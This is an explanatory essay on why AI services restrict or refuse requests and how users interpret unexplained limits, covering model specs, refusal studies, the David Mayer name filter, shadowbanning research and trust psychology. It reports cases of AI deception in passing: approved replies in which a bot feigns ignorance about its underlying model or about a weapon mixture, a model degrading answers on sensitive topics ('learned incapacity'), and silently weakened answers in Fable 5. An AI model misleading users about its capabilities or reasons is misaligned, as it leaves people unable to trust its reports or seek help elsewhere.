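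Companies explain paid tiers the least. They list what each price buys but seldom say whether a cheaper plan lacks a feature because it is expensive to run or because leaving it out encourages people to upgrade. Customers can usually infer that money is involved. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had moved large business customers to prices based on the tokens they use. This makes the commercial limit clearer, because the customer's own budget largely replaces the cap.

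Companies also change allowances by resetting them, so a single date may not describe the timing fully. OpenAI distinguishes automatic resets, which take effect at once, from banked resets, which subscribers save for later, and paid resets, which it sells to selected subscribers. It warns that even a "global" reset may not cover every account. An automatic reset helps people who have just run out but does nothing for those who have been saving their allowance. A banked reset is fairer to those who save, although it expires. Paid resets suggest that the company can sometimes serve people who have reached their limit, and that the remaining obstacle is price.

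### Why did Anthropic withhold Claude Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organizations. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software that wide access could help attackers, and that defenders should have time to fix the flaws first. Skeptics suggested that Anthropic may instead have lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone, or wanted the publicity that comes with a model too dangerous to release.

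The timing fits a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic had tightened its peak-hour limits in March, and it released Fable 5 in June, a month after the SpaceX deal. But a shortage can't explain why it then kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The two models have the same weights, so a given request should take about as much computing on either. They differed in their safeguards, as you would expect if the reason was safety. The US government's order in June, reportedly over Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, also suggests that people outside the company took the danger seriously. A shortage may still have made the decision in April easier.

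The marketing explanation is harder to test, because a true warning about a powerful model attracts as much attention as an exaggerated one. Withholding a model costs a company sales, which is some evidence that the company believes its own warning. This evidence is weaker if Anthropic had too few chips to serve many more customers. The publicity probably benefited Anthropic, whether or not it motivated the decision.

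OpenAI faced the same suspicion in 2019, when it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Critics accused it of seeking attention. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fear turned out to be exaggerated, but that doesn't prove it was insincere. Claims about Mythos are easier to check, because people can test whether an exploit works.

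Who a company excludes can also suggest its reason. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos by who they were and what they would do with it, which makes sense if the concern is misuse. When OpenAI paused new $200 subscriptions in September 2026, it let existing subscribers keep their access and turned away new ones regardless of their intended use, which makes more sense as a way to ration computing power than as a way to prevent harm.

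## Can the model itself say why it declined?

Users who get no explanation from the company can ask the assistant. It can often report a rule or instruction in the text it reads. If the cause lies elsewhere in the product, its answer is usually a guess. Its maker may also have trained it to withhold some reasons.

### What the written rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a model that receives a request its rules forbid should by default briefly explain why it can't answer in full, then help as far as the rules allow. If the user has openly stated an illegal purpose, a plain "Sorry, I can't help with that" is enough.

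The model is required to give a reason only when local law forces it to leave out something that OpenAI's own rules would allow. It must then state in every affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI does not promise users as full an explanation of its own restrictions.

Businesses that build on the model can add restrictions. Under the rules, the model should keep the text of a business's instructions private and avoid confirming that confidential instructions exist, but it shouldn't follow an instruction silently if that would mislead the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business allows only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers, rather than give kilometers without comment or refuse outright.

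That protection ends if the business explicitly marks the instruction as confidential. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing confidential information. It expects the lower-ranked outcomes to matter mainly when someone tries to trick the model into leaking information. But in another example, which involves an ordinary product, a business tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, OpenAI approves the reply that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI adds that misleading people with the model's answers may violate its usage policies, so the business could still be at fault.

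OpenAI discloses in the Spec that it hides its models' full reasoning partly because the reasoning may contain material that breaks the rules and partly "for competitive reasons". Anthropic's help pages give no commercial reason for blocking attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and its *Model Release Notes* list a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" among the additions of August 18, 2026. On October 29 the company reorganized the whole document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also removed much of the detailed style guidance. The advice on explaining refusals was in the style chapter, so it may have been changed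 or removed, while the rules on lying and confidentiality were in other chapters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

Under Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, whatever a business has instructed, so that they can look for help elsewhere, but it doesn't have to tell them why. A business can tell Claude to keep the business's instructions private and not to reveal which model a product uses, but Claude shouldn't deny being Claude. Fred's reply would therefore at least be doubtful under Anthropic's rules.

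The constitution also treats it as dishonest for Claude to deliberately give a weaker answer while pretending otherwise. Five months later, Anthropic built a safeguard into Fable 5 that weakened some answers without telling users. The company didn't strictly break the rule, which covers what Claude does and not what Anthropic does to Claude, but the result for users would have been the same.

### The reasons models gave for refusing harmful prompts

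Li and colleagues recorded how models explain refusals. They collected 3,200 responses to harmful prompts from the 16 models. The models refused 77% of the time (about 2,460 responses) and complied at least partly 21% of the time. In the other 2%, a separate safety filter blocked the request. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-5.5, to sort the refusals by stated reason. Its categories matched those of human coders in 72 of the 77 refusals checked.

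| Reason given | What belongs in the category | Share of refusals | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% | "This could seriously hurt someone." |
| None | No substantive reason | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Policy | The model's rules, guidelines or programming forbid it | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow this." |
| Inability | The model lacks a tool, access, knowledge, or a human trait such as feelings | 1% | "I have no access to that account." |

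The categories record the reason a response gave, which may not be what caused the refusal. A response can attribute the refusal to an ethical problem with the request or to the company's policy, and both can be true at once, since a company may forbid help with weapons because weapons hurt people. But a response that gives only the ethical reason leaves out that a company set the limit. A pharmacist who asks about doses and gets a lecture about drug abuse doesn't learn whose rule it was or whether it was meant to cover pharmacists.

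Models differed widely in how often they gave a reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas GPT-4o gave no reason in 92%. Two of Meta's older Llama models gave no reason in 77% and 68% of theirs. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o and the Llama models often repeated a template, and suggested that cruder safety training might be the cause. This fits OpenAI's statement in the Spec that its older models usually refuse briefly and neutrally, while those from GPT-5 on tend to explain and offer safe help.

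Letting a model reason before it answers didn't reliably make it explain its refusals more often. With reasoning switched on, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave no reason in 9% of refusals, compared with 18% with reasoning off, but the pattern didn't hold for all the models Li and colleagues tested both ways.

Harmful prompts can't show how models explain technical or commercial limits. Few of them involve a task the model is unable to do, so the 1% figure for inability would probably be higher among ordinary requests, such as one for today's train delays. To study commercial limits, researchers could put one in the system prompt, ask for something it forbids, and ask the model why it declined.

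The models also answered through a service for developers. In ChatGPT or the Claude app, the company's system prompt could change how a model words its refusals.

### Why a model's explanation may be wrong

Suppose the developer who got the four-line patch asks the assistant why its answer was so short. Of the six possible causes, only the instruction to keep answers short is certain to be in the text the model reads, and the company may want to keep that instruction private. The model cannot directly observe a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning. It also cannot tell whether a quota rule, a classifier or the developer's employer routed the request to it, unless the product adds this information to the conversation. It will probably still give a fluent answer, perhaps that the code needed only a small fix, and that answer might be true.

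OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely has information about "what safeguards exist outside the model". When a separate filter blocks a request, as happened in 2% of Li and colleagues' cases, the model has made no decision that it could explain. A notice from the product is better evidence of such a block than the model's explanation, because the notice can come from the filter itself.

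The model may not know its own settings. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer sets a maximum response length and a user then asks for changes to a file that is too long to fit. The model should explain the limit, send the first part and offer to continue. It can do this only because OpenAI tells it the limit. Without that information, it might start on the whole file, stop in the middle of a line and have little basis for explaining why.

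Training can also teach a model to give the wrong explanation for a refusal. If a model sees thousands of examples in which a refusal comes with a sentence about harm, it may learn to cite harm even when that isn't the reason. OpenAI hasn't reported this, but the risk is plausible, and the company acknowledges two related problems. Training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec, and a model can produce the right output in training for unintended reasons. The Spec is also partly a target, usually describing behavior up to three months ahead of what OpenAI's models do. Users therefore can't assume that a model follows the Spec's rules on explaining refusals.

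One of the Spec's examples suggests a better method. A user asks why the model won't write erotica for them and their wife. In the approved reply, the model looks for background information, reports that OpenAI's policies currently forbid explicit sexual content, and adds that the company has considered allowing it. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the model makes its own case for the ban. This is sensible because the user can check a published policy, whereas the model's own justification may have nothing to do with why the company made the rule. The method works only if the company has published the rule and its reasons.

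### How refusals differ inside a model

A model could explain its refusals more accurately if its internal calculations distinguished between lacking an answer and having to withhold one. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for that difference between safety-based refusals and knowledge-based ones, which have a technical reason because the model lacks the information.

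The researchers built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, one prompt might ask for an invented person's phone number, which nobody can know, and another for a real private person's number, which the model should protect. The other two prompts are controls that use nearly the same wording to ask something harmless that the model can answer. The researchers tested three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a version of each that they had trained further in both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended.

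A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. Son and colleagues subtracted the numbers for each control from those for the matching refusal prompt and averaged the differences to get one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the layer where the directions agreed most, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. The directions were therefore roughly 38 to 46 degrees apart, so the two kinds of refusal are clearly related but not the same.

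They also split each direction into a part that both share and a part of its own, and found lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 for the shared part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the rest. These lengths give no information beyond the cosine, because they are always cos(θ/2) and sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two directions. Even directions at right angles, which have nothing in common, would have a "shared" part of length 0.71.

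In a separate test, Son and colleagues trained simple detectors on the models' internal numbers. A detector trained to tell safety refusals from their controls could also pick out knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A detector trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The safety signal therefore seems to contain more of what refusals have in common, while the knowledge signal seems more specialized.

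The two kinds of refusal differ mainly in the upper layers, which run later. There, knowledge refusals line up with representations of uncertainty, and safety refusals with representations of policy. Son and colleagues say the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

An accurate explanation is therefore possible in principle, at least for these two kinds of refusal, because the models hold information that distinguishes them. But the explanation a user reads may not be based on that information. Son and colleagues took their measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They also deliberately chose clear cases, and their models have 7 to 9 billion parameters (learned numbers), far fewer than leading assistants are thought to have. The comparison doesn't include commercial refusals. Inside a model, a ban on discussing a competitor's products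 might look much like a safety rule, since in both cases the model has an answer and withholds it. If so, the internal signals would help separate "don't know" from "not allowed", but not a safety reason from a commercial one.

### Rules worded as inability

The approved refusals in the Spec nearly always use "can't", even for things the model is able to do. OpenAI approves of "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" and rejects "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" because it might sound judgmental. In everyday English, "can't" often means "not allowed to", but it can also mean "unable to". Someone who reads it as "unable to" may underestimate what the system can do, or waste time looking for a more capable model when the obstacle is a policy.

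Commercial restrictions can sound like inability too. In one example, a business has limited a bot to recipes and a user asks for sports news. The approved reply begins, "My area of expertise is culinary recipes and advice." The model could presumably discuss sports, but the business has chosen not to offer that. It does little harm if someone believes that a recipe bot knows nothing about football, but OpenAI has a better example, in which a customer asks a shop's bot about a refund. The bot replies that it isn't authorized to give refunds and that a member of staff in the store must approve them. In a reply just as short, the bot gives the real obstacle and tells the customer where to go.

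Vague wording does more damage when it hides that a topic is forbidden. OpenAI counts "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" as a violation when a user asks about Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989. The company objects mainly to avoiding the subject at all, but the wording makes the refusal worse because "scope" suggests a gap in the product rather than a decision to exclude the topic.

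In rare cases, OpenAI wants the model to feign ignorance. Suppose someone has guessed that three chemicals, mixed in a certain order, make a weapon, and asks the model whether it knows of any use for the mixture. A refusal would confirm the guess. The person could reconstruct the whole recipe by asking about one step after another and noting which questions the model refused. The approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any such use, which OpenAI calls a lie of omission.

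This is a strong argument for a narrow exception, since a truthful refusal would reveal what the rule protects. But an honest chemist who asks the same question also gets a false answer, and people who know about the exception have a little less reason to believe "I don't know" on dangerous subjects. OpenAI expects such questions to be extremely unlikely in normal use.

It is hard to tell how often models falsely claim they are unable to do something. Li and colleagues' 1% is about 25 refusals, and some of those claims of inability may have been true. A bare "I can't help with that" counts as giving no reason, so the 23% probably includes the ambiguous uses of "can't".

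The paper *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (December 2025) uses the term "learned incapacity" for a related pattern. In one 86-turn conversation, a model performed normally on most subjects but repeatedly failed to give useful answers on subjects that were sensitive for its provider. The term is an analogy with learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated failure. It describes only the model's behavior, not what happens inside the model.

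The evidence is thin. One conversation can't show how common the pattern is, and each refusal may have made the next more likely, because a model reads its own earlier answers. A model with no information about its provider's internal policies might also respond much like one trained to withhold it. Measurements like Son and colleagues' might separate the two explanations, but they require access to a model's internal numbers, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude.

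## Why do people suspect a hidden motive behind an unexplained limit?

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT wouldn't write the name "David Mayer". It replied "I'm unable to produce a response", reported an error and ended the chat. Asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left didn't help, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. The message gave no cause, and OpenAI explained the problem on December 3, a week after someone first raised the question on Reddit.

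In the meantime, users came up with their own theories. Five threads appeared on Reddit's forum for conspiracy theories, where many people supposed the name meant David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that antisemitic conspiracy theories often target. Others suspected a request under European privacy law, or a block aimed at a Chechen rebel who had once used the name as an alias. A participant in *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting "David Mayer"?* tested the last idea by asking about the rebel. ChatGPT used his real name freely and broke down only after a question about his aliases, which would be an odd way to censor him. The alias had already caused years of trouble for a theater professor in Manchester named David Mayer, who died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether he had anything to do with the block, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT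 say this dead professor's name?*

Users soon found five more names that ended a chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a filter on ChatGPT's output because the same names caused no trouble in the API. One of the names belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed he went to prison for bribery. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica thought similar complaints probably explained the other names, although ChatGPT had no difficulty with the name of Mark Walters, who had actually sued OpenAI for defamation.

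OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and, according to Mind Matters, also referred to internal privacy tools. OpenAI lifted that block, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names still didn't work and that the company hadn't explained why. When the newspaper asked ChatGPT about the earlier problem, the chatbot gave a very broad guess, suggesting "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets".

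According to OpenAI, the Mayer block had a technical reason, a fault in a tool that existed for other purposes. The filter on Hood's name probably had both a safety and a commercial reason, because it protected him from a false accusation and the company from a lawsuit. Users saw the same error message in both cases, so a deliberate block looked like a malfunction. The people who suspected a hidden list of names were right. The Rothschild theory had no evidence, and five threads on a conspiracy forum can't show how many ChatGPT users believed it.

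### How social media users explain hidden moderation

Researchers have studied this kind of guessing mostly on social media, where "shadowbanning" means making someone's posts less visible without telling them. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US research and advocacy group, 9.2% of social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year (MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*). Thakur, the group's research director, wrote in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that 39% of these users blamed their political views and 29% their positions on social issues. He added that the belief had contributed to "conspiratorial attitudes" toward the companies.

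If 39% of the 9.2% suspected a political motive, that is about 3.6% of all users. Platforms rarely explain why a post did badly, so hidden moderation could be the cause of almost any disappointing result, but most people don't conclude that it was.

People who suspect that a platform is limiting the reach of their posts have little evidence. In a US survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, the most common sign, which 44% relied on, was a drop in likes and other engagement, but a dull post can cause the same drop. Almost as many, 42%, looked for their posts from a second account, which is a better test because it can reveal that a post is missing altogether.

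The companies' denials have made the guessing harder. In 2020 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said "Shadowbanning is not a thing", according to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*. Platforms usually base such denials on a 2001 meaning of the word, according to Inforrm (2022), and most admit that they reduce the visibility of some posts. Mosseri's statement could therefore be true in his sense of the word even if it was false in the sense users had in mind. Similarly, an AI company could truthfully deny changing a model when it had changed the instructions it gives the model.

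Kelley Cotter took the title of her study, *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, from Mosseri's words. She interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and read posts, blogs and videos about the dispute. She coined the term "black box gaslighting" for a platform using its reputation as the only real expert on its algorithms to make users doubt what they have learned about how those algorithms work. If an influencer correctly notices that posts with a certain hashtag stop reaching strangers, and the company denies that this happens, the influencer can't inspect the system to check, and other people are likely to believe the company. Cotter also points out that the platform's own account is partial.

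Her study is good evidence that denials can silence sound criticism, though 17 interviews can't show how often that happens. People also can't use the concept of gaslighting to tell which criticisms are sound, because a company that truthfully denies a false accusation sounds much the same as one that is gaslighting its users.

### Which suspicions about hidden moderation proved true?

Pole dancers correctly suspected Instagram of hiding their posts. In 2019 the company apologized for hiding posts under the hashtags they used most, which it said it had done in error. It later added a page where people can check whether their posts have broken its rules for recommendations. LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) describes a survey of 100 pole dancers in which 65% said the page's notices had not improved their experience,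 and some still felt "gaslit".

Twitter's case is less clear. In 2018 the site briefly stopped suggesting the names of several Republican politicians in its search bar (Nicholas, *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*). Twitter denied shadowbanning and described such problems as bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested that explanation by checking more than 2.5 million profiles for three restrictions, including one that keeps an account out of search results even when someone types its exact name.

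If a bug restricted accounts at random, the restricted ones should be spread evenly across the site. In the random sample, 2.34% of accounts had a restriction. But among 703 accounts connected to one user, 45% did, or about 319 accounts, compared with the 16 expected by chance. Overall, an account that had interacted with a restricted one was nearly four times as likely to be restricted itself.

This is strong evidence against a random bug. It is much weaker evidence of intent, because a faulty spam detector would also hit clusters of similar accounts. It doesn't support a political motive. *False Accusation* (2021), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concluded that the claim that social media companies censor conservatives was false.

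Even careful comparisons can lead to a false accusation. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 TikTok videos every hour, from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three political topics. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent evidence, one side appeared to reach fewer people, and the odds of this happening by chance were below one in 10^140. But repeated readings of the same video mostly duplicate each other, and when they compared accounts instead, the difference disappeared. The side that had looked suppressed had larger accounts, and on Israel and Palestine it posted mostly in Arabic. Both could affect views per follower without any action by TikTok. The study can't exclude a small effect or the demotion of individual posts.

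In these cases, users were better at noticing that something had changed than at working out why. Users who complained about Claude's quality were also right that it had declined, but the motive they suspected was mostly unproven.

### Does uncertainty itself cause suspicion?

*The psychology of conspiracy theories*, a review by Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017), reports that people distressed by uncertainty tend to believe more in conspiracy theories. It also cites research showing that people with a strong need for definite answers are more likely to believe prominent conspiracy theories about events that have no clear official explanation. The second finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a better explanation would have changed anyone's mind.

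Experiments in *Belief in conspiracy theories* (Van Prooijen and Jostmann, 2013) come closer to a causal test. In the first, the researchers varied what participants learned about the morality of oil companies and whether participants were made to think about uncertainty, then asked whether oil companies had helped plan the war in Iraq. The information about morality affected the answers only among participants who had been made to think about uncertainty. The second experiment used an invented newspaper article about an African political leader who died in a car crash, and had similar results.

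Uncertainty made people rely more on what they thought of the authority, which can make a conspiracy seem either more or less plausible. If the same holds for AI products, an unexplained limit will do little harm to a company that users consider decent and a lot to one they already distrust. That would help explain why two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same unexplained error.

The support for this is still modest. The second experiment usefully tested the idea with a different story, but the same researchers conducted it. In later experiments, Van Prooijen (2016), in *Sometimes inclusion breeds suspicion*, found that a sense of belonging increased conspiracy beliefs only among people who were unsure of themselves. That fits the idea that uncertainty makes people more sensitive to social information, but it isn't a replication, because he varied belonging rather than an authority's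 morality. Findings about wars and politicians' deaths also may not apply to something as different as a chatbot that gives shorter answers.

### Incompetence, dishonesty and profit

Users care about the cause of a limit partly because they forgive mistakes more easily than dishonesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a video of an accountant's job interview. The recruiter had heard that she once filed a tax return that understated a client's gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

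An apology generally worked better after the mistake, and a denial worked better after the deliberate act. The pattern was strongest in how honest the students thought she was (a standardized effect of 0.44). It was weaker for hiring her (0.20) and for the responsibilities they would give her (0.14), and it didn't appear in their ratings of her competence.

Kim and colleagues explain this by what people think a single act reveals. One brilliant piece of work shows that an accountant is skilled, because an incompetent one couldn't produce it, but one bad piece doesn't show incompetence, because even skilled accountants have bad days. Honesty works the other way round. One honest act proves little, because dishonest people behave honestly whenever it suits them, but people assume that an honest accountant would never falsify a tax return. They therefore take an apology for falsifying one as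 confirmation that the accountant is dishonest.

An assistant can get worse because of a bug, which is a failure of competence, or because of a secret downgrade to save money, which is a failure of integrity. In a pilot study with 71 students, an unproven accusation about either an accountant's competence or her honesty lowered trust in both.

Denial is risky because evidence of guilt may come out later. When it did in a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, an earlier apology left more trust than a denial. But *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) found the opposite for a company accused of corruption. The results may differ because one study concerns a person and the other an organization. A guilty company could reasonably conclude from either study that it should deny the accusation while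 the evidence stays hidden.

People may find a commercial reason unfair even though it isn't dishonest in itself. In *Perceptions of Price Unfairness* (1999), Margaret Campbell found that the same price increase seemed less fair when people inferred a bad motive for it, and that people gave a firm with a good reputation the benefit of the doubt. This is relevant to usage caps because a company that cuts the allowance on a fixed-price plan in effect raises the price of each task.

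Users might accept a small model that a company trained for its free plan more readily than its best model with the reasoning turned down. In *Consumer Response to Versioning*, Gershoff, Kivetz and Keinan (2012) found that people tended to consider it unfair when a company made a cheaper product by removing or degrading features of a better one. They were also less willing to buy from the brand, even though the cheaper product would have been no more useful if the company had designed it from scratch. The analogy with AI models isn't exact, because turning down the reasoning saves computing power with every use, whereas disabling a feature in a finished device may save nothing. Users who knew about the saving might judge the limit less harshly, or they might take it as proof of greed.

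### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that, before noticing anything unusual, a subscriber thinks there is a 10% chance that the company has secretly downgraded the model, a 30% chance that a fault has made it worse, and a 60% chance that nothing has changed. The subscriber has a 90% chance of noticing a decline if the model is worse, and a 20% chance of mistakenly perceiving one if nothing has changed.

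The subscriber now notices a decline. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of noticing a decline in that case, which gives 0.09 for a secret downgrade, 0.27 for a fault and 0.12 for no change. Dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives updated probabilities of 19%, 56% and 25%. The probability of a secret downgrade has nearly doubled, and it is reasonable to suspect one, but a fault is still three times as likely.

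Then the company denies having secretly made the model worse. The probability of that denial is 0.9 if the company did so, 0.7 if there is a fault, since the company might find the fault and report that instead, and 0.95 if the company changed nothing. The updated probabilities are 21% that the company secretly made the model worse, 49% that there is a fault and 30% that the company changed nothing.

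The denial has made a secret downgrade slightly *more* likely. A guilty company would say almost the same thing as an innocent one, so the denial mainly makes a fault less likely. If lying were so risky that a guilty company would deny the downgrade only one time in ten, the same denial would cut the probability of a secret downgrade from 19% to 3%.

One proven concealment raises the starting probability that a company is hiding a downgrade the next time. Suppose an open company hides a downgrade in 2% of comparable situations and a secretive one in 50%, and the subscriber thinks there is a one in six chance that this company is secretive. The average is the 10% used above. If the company is then caught hiding a downgrade, the chance that it is secretive rises to five in six, and the starting probability for the next case rises to 42%. If it had been open instead, the starting probability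 would have fallen only to about 6%. Kim and colleagues describe this asymmetry, and here it follows from the arithmetic without any bias on the subscriber's part.

| | Secret downgrade | Fault | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| After noticing a decline | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| After the denial | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| At the start, after one proven concealment | 42% | 19% | 39% |
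| After noticing a decline | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| After the denial | 64% | 23% | 14% |

The figures are rounded. In the lower half of the table, a secret downgrade is the most likely explanation, even though the subscriber has noticed the same decline and read the same denial as in the upper half. How far a real case should move the starting point depends on what the company concealed. Anthropic hid the restriction in Fable 5 from the people it affected but described it in the system card, so it concealed less than a company whose secret came out through a leak.

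### When does suspicion become a conspiracy belief?

A mistaken suspicion can still be reasonable, as long as evidence can change it. Albarracín (2020), in *Knowledge, Ego Defense, and Social Integration in the Processing of Fake News*, describes a conspiracy theory as a set of beliefs that powerful hidden forces cause events and cover them up. People who believe such a theory learn to distrust information from outside, which protects the theory. By this definition, accusing a company of hiding its motive for a limit doesn't by itself make someone a conspiracy theorist, because companies do sometimes hide what they have done.

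The difference shows when new evidence arrives. Suppose that after its denial, the company in the example publishes a detailed postmortem that identifies a bug. The subscriber thinks there is a 30% chance that a company with a real bug would do this, and a 2% chance that one hiding a downgrade would invent such a document. The subscriber also rules out the possibility that nothing changed, so their estimate of the chance of a secret downgrade falls from 21% to about 3%.

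Another subscriber starts with the same numbers but assumes that a guilty company is as likely to publish a fake postmortem as an honest company is to publish a real one. For this person, the postmortem rules out only the possibility that nothing changed, so the chance of a secret downgrade rises to 30%. If they reason the same way about every later document, no explanation from the company can reduce their suspicion. They might still listen to an outside test or a former employee. A person who rejects those too has the kind of belief that Albarracín describes.

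In the David Mayer case, the Rothschild theory became much less plausible when people discovered that the names of two law professors and an Australian mayor also ended a chat. A list of people who might have complained explained more of the names. Someone who suspected the Rothschilds on Saturday and dropped the idea on Monday was reasoning well enough with very little information, unlike someone who decided that OpenAI had added the other names as a distraction.

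## Does giving a reason make users' trust more accurate?

A stated reason usually makes people less annoyed by a refusal. Few researchers have measured whether it also makes their trust more accurate, so the answer is mostly unknown. The experiment that came closest to measuring this found no improvement.

### Satisfaction, level of trust and accuracy of trust

Suppose an assistant declines to summarize a contract and tells the user that its servers are busy. This explanation may make the user more satisfied and more trusting, but it makes their trust more accurate only if it helps them predict what the assistant will do, such as whether the same request will work tonight. If the company in fact reserves contract summaries for a more expensive plan, the user could end up more satisfied and more trusting, yet wait all evening for a summary that their plan doesn't include.

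A questionnaire can measure how satisfied users are and how much they trust an assistant. It is harder to measure whether their trust is accurate, because researchers also have to know the facts, such as which of the assistant's answers were wrong, and compare them with what users believed.

Early research studied satisfaction and similar impressions. In a 2024 study with about 105 participants, Wester and colleagues found that people considered brief refusals without a reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues treated it as established that explanations can help and asked when they stop helping.

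### Rare and frequent refusals

Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. The answers appeared as if an AI system were typing them, but the researchers had prepared them in advance. Four of the five groups also saw refusals. Two of those groups read only that the system was unable to answer. The other two also got a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

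| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals | Satisfaction with refusals (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Rare refusals, no reason | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Rare refusals, with a reason | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Frequent refusals, no reason | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Frequent refusals, with a reason | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly made users' trust more accurate when refusals were rare. When refusals were frequent, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't make up for refusing too often. But repetition may be part of the cause. People in the group with rare refusals read each of the two reasons once, while those in the group with frequent refusals read each twice, and a reason repeated word for word starts to look like a template.

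People were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even when the refusals included a reason. They still rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A company that trains its assistant only to please users could therefore end up with one that guesses instead of refusing.

Neither the refusals nor the reasons helped people tell correct answers from false ones. People rated the correct answers about 0.8 points higher for accuracy on a five-point scale, and this gap was much the same in all five groups.

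The refusals also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues infer that users don't automatically take caution as a sign of good judgment. But the refusals in this experiment didn't reflect good judgment. The researchers rotated them across the questions, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group, and participants were right not to rate those answers as more accurate. If the system had refused four of the nine questions it would otherwise have got wrong, 64% of its remaining answers would have been correct instead of 50%. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice such an improvement, which matters to companies that want refusals to earn trust.

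Participants rated the whole system on 13 items that measured their level of trust, including how trustworthy and reliable it seemed. Refusals and reasons made no significant difference to these ratings on average. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher, and giving them reasons didn't improve their opinion of the system. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones.

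All the reasons in this experiment were technical. They concerned missing or conflicting information, and none mentioned a safety rule or a business decision.

### Safety reasons and vague answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of requests that might raise safety concerns. The 480 participants, all in the United States, played roles such as a nutritionist preparing teaching material or someone writing a misleading diet advertisement. Each participant asked chatbots eight neutral questions and rated the prepared answers on seven-point scales. The table gives the average difference in ratings from a full answer.

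| Response | Satisfaction | Seemed transparent | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Vague answer that doesn't admit to holding anything back | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

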